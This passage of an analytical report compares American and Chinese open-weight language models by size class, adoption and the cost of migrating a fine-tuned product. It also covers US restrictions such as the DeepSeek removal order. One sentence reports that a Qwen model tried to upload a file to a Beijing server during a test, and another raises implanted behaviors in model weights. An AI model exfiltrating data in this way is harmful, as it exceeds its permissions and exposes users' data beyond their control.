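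Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, has no open-weight substitute from any country. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and scores 47, which is 16 points above Inkling 2 Small and 12 above the next Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4, so most of its lead over Inkling is also a lead over other Chinese models. A company that needs this level of performance could buy access to a closed American model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, but it would give up the ability to run the weights itself and to train them however it likes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a November score of 65, though it doesn't name the version of the index.

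Older Kimi models, such as the ones behind Composer 2 (K2.5) and DoorDash's simpler tasks (K2.6), are easier to match. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the first Inkling an Elo rating of 1238 on a test of realistic office work and Kimi K2.6 a rating of 1190. Elo ratings are based on direct comparisons between models' work, and on the usual scale a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of them. Inkling also used fewer tokens, averaging 25,000 per task on the Intelligence Index of the time, compared with 38,000 for Kimi K2.6. DoorDash at least had an American candidate to test, though these results don't show that Inkling would do DoorDash's work equally well.

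### Between 40 and 150 billion parameters

Nvidia leads this size class, but only if we accept the class's stated boundaries. It announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 and expanded the newer 3.5 series in October 2026. According to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充* (2026), Nvidia distilled the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from its own 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra.

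Artificial Analysis ranks models within each size class on a second scale, the Progress Index, which estimates general capability from all of its tests. The numbers are much larger than those of the Intelligence Index, and the two can't be mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* includes these scores:

| Model | Country | Total parameters | Progress Index |
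|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | United States | 120 billion | 284 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | China | 124 billion | 281 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | United States | 74 billion | 269 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | China | 125 billion | 261 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 128 billion | 257 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 117 billion | 240 |

A company that runs Qwen3.5 122B could therefore switch to Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a similarly sized model, and expect somewhat better general performance. This was not possible a year earlier. In December 2025, Understanding AI concluded that none of the new open models from American companies or Mistral were as good as the top Chinese ones.

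However, Alibaba's best recent models are just outside the medium class. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 on the Progress Index, 36 points above Nvidia's model. Artificial Analysis excludes it from the class because it lists the model at 180 billion parameters, but Willison gave its size as 125 billion. If Willison is right, an Alibaba model leads the class by a wide margin. Even at 180 billion parameters, the model would need only about 90 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, compared with 60 for Nvidia's, and it has half as many active parameters.

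The 36-point gap is large. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose Progress Index score of 321 is nearly the same as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's, scores 30 on the Intelligence Index, while Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 14. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during Cohere's test, so some of its users may be looking for an alternative. They would have to accept much lower performance from Nvidia's model or have enough memory to run Inkling 2 Small, which has more than three times as many parameters.

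Nvidia has announced a successor, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027, and says it will generate tokens five times faster with "frontier accuracy" on agentic tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* points out that nobody can check these claims until the model is released. A company choosing a base model today can't count on Nemotron 4 Super.

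### Between 4 and 40 billion parameters

In the 4B-40B range, switching away from Chinese models loses the most capability relative to the hardware. The leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* are Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, both Chinese. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, higher than Beam, which scores 18 with about 19 times as many parameters, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 14 with about 4 times as many.

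A model's size can determine whether a company with one graphics card can use it. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and Beam about 250. Nvidia offers a version of the 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt that fits in 24 gigabytes, but its weights are rounded to 2 bits, which may reduce quality. Even the original is 15 points behind Super VL on the Progress Index, so it would presumably score below Qwen3.8 27B on the Intelligence Index too.

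Western models were much closer in the spring. An Artificial Analysis report from April found that Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B both performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. This account is secondhand and uses an older version of the index, but it suggests that Alibaba gained its present lead with the Qwen3.8 release in August. Gemma 4 is probably a good substitute for anyone who was satisfied with Qwen3.5 27B, but products that need the extra ability of Qwen3.8 have no equally good Western alternative of known similar size.

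Inkling 2 Mini is one of two other models that might narrow the gap. Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 20, the same as Qwen3.8 27B. It is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computing with fewer stored weights. If it fits on the same hardware, it would be the closest American match.

The other is K2 Horizon MoVA 36B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. It was the best non-Chinese model of this size on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *小規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(4B~40B)*. Switching to it would remove a product's dependence on Chinese weights, but a buyer that requires an American or European supplier couldn't use it.

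Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Google's Gemma 4 26B activates about 4 billion. Qwen3.8 27B uses all of its parameters, so the other two should need much less computation per token. For simple, high-volume work such as sorting emails, this saving could matter more than a higher score on difficult tasks.

### Models for phones and other small devices

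Good substitutes exist at 4 billion parameters or fewer. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, the Abu Dhabi institute's K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, score highest. LFM3-1.7B, from the American company Liquid AI, comes next, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3 4B 2507. The Liquid AI model has less than half as many parameters as Alibaba's, which is an advantage on a phone.

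Alibaba's model dates from July 2025, so a newer small Qwen could change the ranking. Nvidia also has a small model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, which uses 4 gigabytes of memory and is meant for voice assistants, game characters and embedded devices.

General rankings are least informative for small models. People are more likely to use a 2-billion-parameter model to label messages or turn a spoken request into a command than to complete a complex office project, and they usually train it on examples of the task first. Scores on difficult general tests may be a poor predictor of how well a model does such a task, so a developer would need to compare the candidates on the task itself.

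Qwen still led adoption among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters in May 2026, despite good substitutes. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in this range were Qwen models, and the other three were Llama 3.2 models that Meta released in 2024. Newer Western models therefore have to compete with old Llama models as well as with Qwen. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) found that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family at the end of 2025, although Meta no longer updated it.

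### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because raw downloads favor small models, Lambert and Brand use the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare each model with others of its size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m within t days of its release. C₁₀ is the cutoff for the model's size class b, defined as the tenth-highest download count among the 20 leading models in that class, each measured t days after its own release. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the cutoff. Lambert and Brand calculate scores at seven ages between 7 and 365 days. They use tenth place instead of the average because one very popular model can make the average about ten times the median.

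OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19.19 times as many downloads as the cutoff for models with 100 to 250 billion parameters after 7 days, and 20.31 times as many after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2, in the class above 250 billion, had fewer downloads than the cutoff for its class at every age that Lambert and Brand checked.

The high score for gpt-oss-120b partly reflects weak competition. By 23 May 2026 it had 37.8 million total downloads, so the 180-day cutoff for its size class can't have been more than about 1.9 million. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the cutoff was already 1.5 million after 60 days. Four of the ten most downloaded models in gpt-oss-120b's class were old Mistral releases. It was easier to stand out in that class than among small models, where Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads in 60 days and scored only 4.09.

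DeepSeek V3.2's low score also needs careful interpretation, because the model started slowly but did not stay unpopular. By 23 May it had 16 million downloads, the fourth most in its class, while the tenth-ranked model had 3.8 million. The cutoff at any age can't have been higher than 3.8 million, so V3.2 must have gained more than 12 million downloads after its last score below 1, unless the two counts cover different files. Automated downloads could have caused this surge.

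Comparing models of the same class and age avoids some of these problems. After 60 days, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had a score of 10.96 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B had 6.71. Both scores use the same cutoff, so the Nvidia model had about 63% more downloads. Developers will evidently try a competitive American model of this size in large numbers.

A publisher can be popular within a class and still have relatively few downloads overall. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia had 30.7 million downloads, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 had 14.8 million and IBM had 8.6 million, according to Lambert and Brand. The three publishers' combined total is about a third of Qwen's downloads in February 2026 alone.

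### How well a base takes further training

The people who depend most on a base model are those who train it further, but the Intelligence Index doesn't measure how well a model improves with further training. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and no examples, then scores the answers. Suppose model A scores 60 on a company's own task and reaches 82 after training, while model B goes from 70 to 78. The company would be better off with A, even though B scored higher before training.

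The best public evidence on how well these models fine-tune is indirect. The derivative counts show that developers fine-tune Qwen most often, while Llama and Gemma have kept about 10% each. Developers wouldn't keep using a base that trained badly, so all three must be at least adequate. But these shares also depend on the range of sizes a publisher offers and on how many tutorials and existing projects use its models, so they are poor evidence that Qwen fine-tunes better than Gemma on the same data.

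A popular model isn't necessarily a common base. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a very high RAM score, but Lambert and Brand don't name OpenAI among the main sources of derivatives. One likely reason is that OpenAI released only finished versions of its gpt-oss models, already trained to reason and follow instructions. Researchers who want to do that training themselves need a raw pretrained version, which Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have all published for popular models.

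Other companies can still modify gpt-oss-120b substantially. Multiverse Computing used it to make HyperNova 60B, which has half as many parameters and scores 224 on the Progress Index, compared with 240 for the original. INTELLECT-3, which the American company Prime Intellect made from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, scores 221 on the same index. The two projects had different goals, so their similar scores don't show which base was easier to work with.

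American start-ups that wanted to train their own version of a large model have often chosen a Chinese base. Interconnects described large Chinese models as crucial tools for such companies at the start of 2026, and gave Cursor's Composer as an example. Some firms have since chosen Nvidia's models. The expense-software company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning them for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

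A publisher's list of customers is weaker evidence, because a company can adopt a model for a minor task, or just try it, without using it as the base of its main product. NVIDIA (2025) named Cursor as an early adopter of Nemotron 3 in December 2025, but three months later Cursor's developer, Anysphere, released Composer 2, built on Kimi.

Nvidia's partners CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce found accuracy improvements of up to 60% after training Nemotron 4 Super further, Tom's Hardware reports. That figure is the best case, and if it is relative, it could mean an increase from 50% to 80% or from 10% to 16%, depending on the starting point. The report doesn't include a comparison with a Qwen model given the same training.

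A fair test would train several base models on the same data with the same budget, choose the best settings for each, and compare the results on new examples. At least one task should be unlikely to appear in any model's original training data. If Alibaba had trained a Qwen model on many mathematics problems, reinforcement learning on mathematics might produce a large gain by bringing out skills the model already had. That gain would be real, but it wouldn't predict how well the model would learn an insurance company's claims procedures.

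Publishers can also make further training easier by releasing more than the weights. Nvidia published training datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (collections of automatically graded tasks) with Nemotron 3, so developers can continue the kind of training Nvidia used without building everything from scratch. Ai2 goes further with OLMo 3, publishing the base models, training data and code. This makes OLMo especially useful to someone worried about implanted behaviors, because outsiders can search the training data and could, with enough computing power, repeat the training.

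Thinking Machines designed Inkling for customization and lets customers fine-tune it on its own service, Tinker. The license is permissive (Apache 2.0), and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* says common programs for running models supported it from the first day. But the company disclosed little about the training data, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in its documentation. A buyer who leaves DeepSeek because nobody can inspect its training data would have much the same problem with Inkling. The publisher's incentives and legal situation may still be a good reason to switch, but relying on them is not a technical check.

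## What moving to another base model takes

Suppose a company runs a customer support assistant on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and wants to move it to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a popular American model of similar size. The company has trained an adapter on 5,000 past conversations. The assistant searches help articles and can look up a customer's order.

### What the company can keep

The company can reuse its training conversations if it saved them as ordinary text, but it has to convert them to Llama's chat format, which uses different markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's. It can also reuse its test questions, although tests that check for exact wording may reject good answers from the new model. Common serving programs such as vLLM run both models, which need about 15 and 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

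An adapter trained on Qwen2.5-7B can't be reused on Llama-3.1-8B because its matrices are the wrong size. Qwen2.5-7B represents each token with 3,584 numbers between layers, and Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. Even if the sizes matched, a copied adapter would usually fail, because separately trained models order their hidden units differently.

The models also have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens and give each token a number. The same number stands for different text in each model, so the company must redo anything it stored as token numbers, such as a list of banned words, and recheck its limits on message length. The search index can usually stay because a separate embedding model produced it. But if that model is also from Alibaba, the company must replace it too and reprocess all its help articles.

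The company has to rewrite its prompts because staff adjusted them by trial and error to suit Qwen. If it used reinforcement learning, it can keep the program that scores answers, but it has to search again for a good learning rate and a good limit on how far training moves the model from its starting point. Safety approvals don't transfer either, so a security team that tested how Qwen handles refund requests has to repeat the tests on Llama.

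A company that stays with Alibaba also has to do much of this work when it upgrades. Qwen3-8B has a different layout from Qwen2.5-7B, so the old adapter wouldn't fit it, and the new model would need its own tests. If a company changes publishers when it was going to upgrade anyway, the extra work is mainly handling the new tokenizer and reviewing the new publisher.

### What it might cost

Computing is a tiny part of the cost. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the company trains on all of them three times, the total is 15 million tokens:

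6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A graphics processor that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 40 minutes. At $3 an hour, the run would cost $2, so 20 attempts with different settings would cost about $40.

Staff time costs far more. The figures below are assumptions for a company that has kept its data and tests.

| Work | Low (days) | High (days) |
|---|---|---|
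| Convert the data, code and server setup | 3 | 10 |
| Rewrite prompts and order lookups | 5 | 15 |
| Train adapters and compare settings | 5 | 15 |
| Have support staff review answers | 5 | 20 |
| Repeat security, privacy and legal reviews | 5 | 30 |
| Run both models side by side and move customers gradually | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 28 | 105 |

At $1,000 a day, the work costs between $28,000 and $105,000. Renting a second processor for a month adds about $2,000. Two people could finish in three to eleven weeks. DoorDash estimates up to six months for one embedded model, and the longer time is plausible if other systems depend on that model's output.

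A company that has lost its training data would pay much more. If an employee needs five minutes to write or correct each example, 5,000 examples take 52 working days, which almost triples the low estimate.

The company also needs enough test questions to detect a decline. With 800 questions and two models that each answer 90% correctly, chance alone could produce a gap of almost three percentage points, assuming their errors are independent. A real decline of two points could therefore go unnoticed. Airbnb reports that its assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, and at that volume a two-point decline would mean 1,600 more bad answers daily.

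### Carrying the fine-tuning across

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by copying the weight changes from fine-tuning onto a new base model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the base Llama 3.1 8B. The newer model became much better at following instructions without further training.

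This method does not carry over the old base weights, so it would not copy a behavior hidden in them. But it depends on the two models being closely related, as successive Llama releases are. Because it works best between two models from the same family, it is of little use to someone who wants to move off Qwen because they distrust Alibaba, its developer.

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) can move an adapter's skill between unrelated models without the full original dataset. A language model generates new examples based on a few real ones, and a filter keeps those that resemble the old training data. The old model, with its adapter attached, generates answers to these examples, which are then used to train a new adapter on the new base. In tests with Llama and Gemma models, the new adapters mostly matched or beat the old ones, even when the two bases came from different families.

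Trans-LoRA is a form of distillation, so the new model can pick up Qwen's visible habits from Qwen's answers. Training on the original support conversations avoids this if human staff wrote the replies. If Qwen wrote them, the new model would still be learning from Qwen.

A closed American model could act as the teacher instead, but its terms of use may forbid training other models on its outputs. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated this as a breach of its terms when Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had done it.

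### A setting, a server or a trained model

The support assistant is moderately hard to switch. Switching is easiest for a company that sends its requests through a service like OpenRouter, because it has no weights or adapter to replace. It only has to change the model's name in a setting, though it should still test its prompts on the new model.

Even when users can switch models in a menu, some of a product's features can still depend on one supplier. Cursor's users can choose among models from several companies, and those who want to keep using OpenAI's models after it leaves can enter their own OpenAI key. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that this key works for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations.

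When a company hosts its own model, the rest of its product usually sends requests to an internal address. An engineer can load different weights behind that address in minutes and restore the old ones just as quickly if something goes wrong. The estimate is in weeks because engineers have to get the new model to behave well enough to keep. A company that uses Qwen without fine-tuning can skip the adapter work, which may be why DoorDash said it could move most of its uses almost immediately.

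A product like Composer 2 is much harder to move, because Anysphere put Kimi K2.5 through several stages of training and would have to repeat them on another base. If continued pretraining used one trillion tokens, an arbitrary figure, and the new base also had 32 billion active parameters, this stage alone would take about 180,000 processor-hours and cost $530,000 under the same assumptions about processors. Reinforcement learning could cost more, since the model has to generate long attempts at each task. Anysphere could reuse its data and graded tasks, but they might not work as well on the new base.

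### Supply from China

A Chinese publisher can't easily take back a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The company with the support assistant could keep using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even if Alibaba deleted every online copy. Alibaba released that model under the Apache 2.0 license, which grants permanent copyright permission.

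Newer releases may come with stricter terms. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. That requirement would affect a company the size of Airbnb before it affected a start-up, and only if the company wanted the newer model.

Beijing may also restrict supply. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology. The article says the motives were national security and control over advanced technology, and that American models such as Mythos had added to the concern.

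The committees treat these reports as part of a plan in which China makes its models cheap to adopt and then puts those who depend on them at a disadvantage. This reading is somewhat inconsistent, because limiting exports would also slow the spread of Chinese models, which the committees say Beijing wants. The newspaper's explanation, that Beijing wants to keep its best technology at home, doesn't require such a plan. Under either explanation, customers would lose access to future models.

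How much that loss matters depends on the product. A support assistant that answers questions about bookings could run on the same weights for years, but a coding tool would fall behind its competitors within months if they had better bases.

### Supply from American companies

Closed American models carry a more immediate risk of withdrawal, because the supplier runs them and can cut off access. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI used a change-of-ownership clause to end its agreement with Cursor. It announced this in late August 2026 and proposed 12 November as the last day, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks. It also said it would not provide any future models in the meantime.

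According to Engadget, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, citing its "experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". OpenAI apparently had no complaint about Cursor's product or payments. A customer can therefore lose access to a closed model because of a dispute between the customer's new owner and the model's supplier.

The damage to Cursor was probably limited. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share at about 5%, though Engadget describes this as a share of customers and Tom's Guide as a share of model traffic. The two shares could differ widely if OpenAI's users send more requests than others. Anthropic said it would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

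Moonshot could not have cut off Composer 2 in this way, because Anysphere had its own copy of the weights. For a company worried mainly about continued access, a downloaded Chinese model may be safer than a closed American one. A downloaded American model such as Llama or Inkling gives the same protection without the concerns about a Chinese publisher.

### The DeepSeek order

The main federal restriction targets only DeepSeek. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 on 24 July 2026, and the department made it public on 19 October. It directs civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the removal also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

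Agencies can request an exception, for instance to protect an essential function. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says they must apply within 60 days of the order's issuance. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, almost a month before the order became public. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a software supplier might have learned of it too late to ask its government customer to request an exception.

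Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's online service and app, which collect personal data and send users' prompts to China. Those reasons don't apply to DeepSeek weights running on an agency's own servers. The department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in the iPhone app's code, which isn't evidence about the weights.

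The phrase "DeepSeek implementations" leaves some cases unclear. Cogito v2.1 contains DeepSeek's weights, so it probably falls under the order. A Llama model trained on R1's answers contains none of those weights, but its developer used DeepSeek to make it. An agency could also easily miss an undeclared derivative.

The order may have removed very little. According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, the Department of Agriculture told reporters in June 2025 that it knew of one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, which it had blocked. An informal White House review also found nothing significant. But blocking a website does not reveal a DeepSeek model inside a supplier's software, so these checks provide little evidence about the products the order added.

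Congress had already limited DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems in late 2025, and the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had their own bans, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) describes a broader bill, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats, that would have barred all AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries from federal agencies.

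### Wider bans and a national initiative

The two House chairmen want to extend the restrictions to every Chinese developer. Their November report proposes banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. It would also bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. Yeni Şafak reports that Congress has enacted none of this.

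The contract ban could have the widest effect, depending on how Congress defined contract work. If it covered only the software a contractor delivers, a company could keep using Qwen for its other customers. If it covered all the tools a contractor's programmers use, many companies would have to find out which base models their coding assistants contain. The grant rule would probably do less, because most companies download these models for free.

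A general ban on private use would face legal and practical obstacles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security said officials may worry about harming start-ups that rely on the models. Both instead suggested setting procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

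Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese models take customers from American developers. CNAS (2026) says the spread of these models among American firms is displacing American open-source AI developers. A ban would give those developers more customers but reduce the pressure on them to match Chinese prices.

Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the second point with a comparison to electric cars. It argues that high tariffs on Chinese cars left Americans with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is useful for thinking about foreign markets, since an American ban on Qwen wouldn't stop developers in other countries from building on it. Prices are a weaker parallel, because companies can already run some American open-weight models for about the same price as Chinese ones.

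The chairmen also propose a national initiative to develop American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared tests, and federal agencies would be early customers. Uren thinks this is the report's best idea and that it could include a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The most contentious part is "lawful access to American frontier models for training". Uren explains that this would let developers of open-weight models legally train on the outputs of closed models. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose it strongly, since they would be helping to create free competitors to their own products. Lawful access would also make a student model's training data easier to document, because developers would no longer have a reason to hide which model they had copied.

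An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues more broadly for American open-weight AI. It compares these models to open-source software, which gave many companies a shared foundation to build on. Microsoft has a commercial interest, since it rents out computers that run such models.

Better American models would reduce what companies lose by switching, and shared tests could shorten some security reviews, but neither would remove the work specific to each product. Even with an excellent substitute, the company in the example would have to train a new adapter and check the answers its customers receive.

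### How far the Huawei comparison goes

The chairmen's comparison with Huawei and ZTE network equipment is largely about delay. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it. According to Smalley, the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

The comparison describes fairly well how dependence grows. Each buyer saves money by choosing the cheap product and has little reason to consider the combined risk to the country. Replacing the product also gets harder as engineers connect more systems to it. This is a reason to start keeping records and tests early, when doing so takes little work.

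Replacing the network equipment is a poor guide to the cost of removing a base model, because a company can copy new weights onto the computers it already has. The $5 billion that Congress provided to replace the equipment would pay for about 47,000 migrations at the high estimate for the support assistant. Migrating a product like Composer 2 would cost much more, but far fewer companies have one.

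The comparison also fails because a carrier that buys Huawei equipment continues to depend on the company for parts and software updates, whereas a downloaded model needs nothing more from Alibaba. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the weights and selling the products around them, which would restore that dependence for anyone who ran Qwen on Alibaba's cloud. The strategy hasn't drawn in Airbnb, which runs Qwen on an American provider's servers.

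The chairmen are right, however, that models are harder to trace than radios, so a removal program for models might spend more on identifying what to replace than on the replacements.
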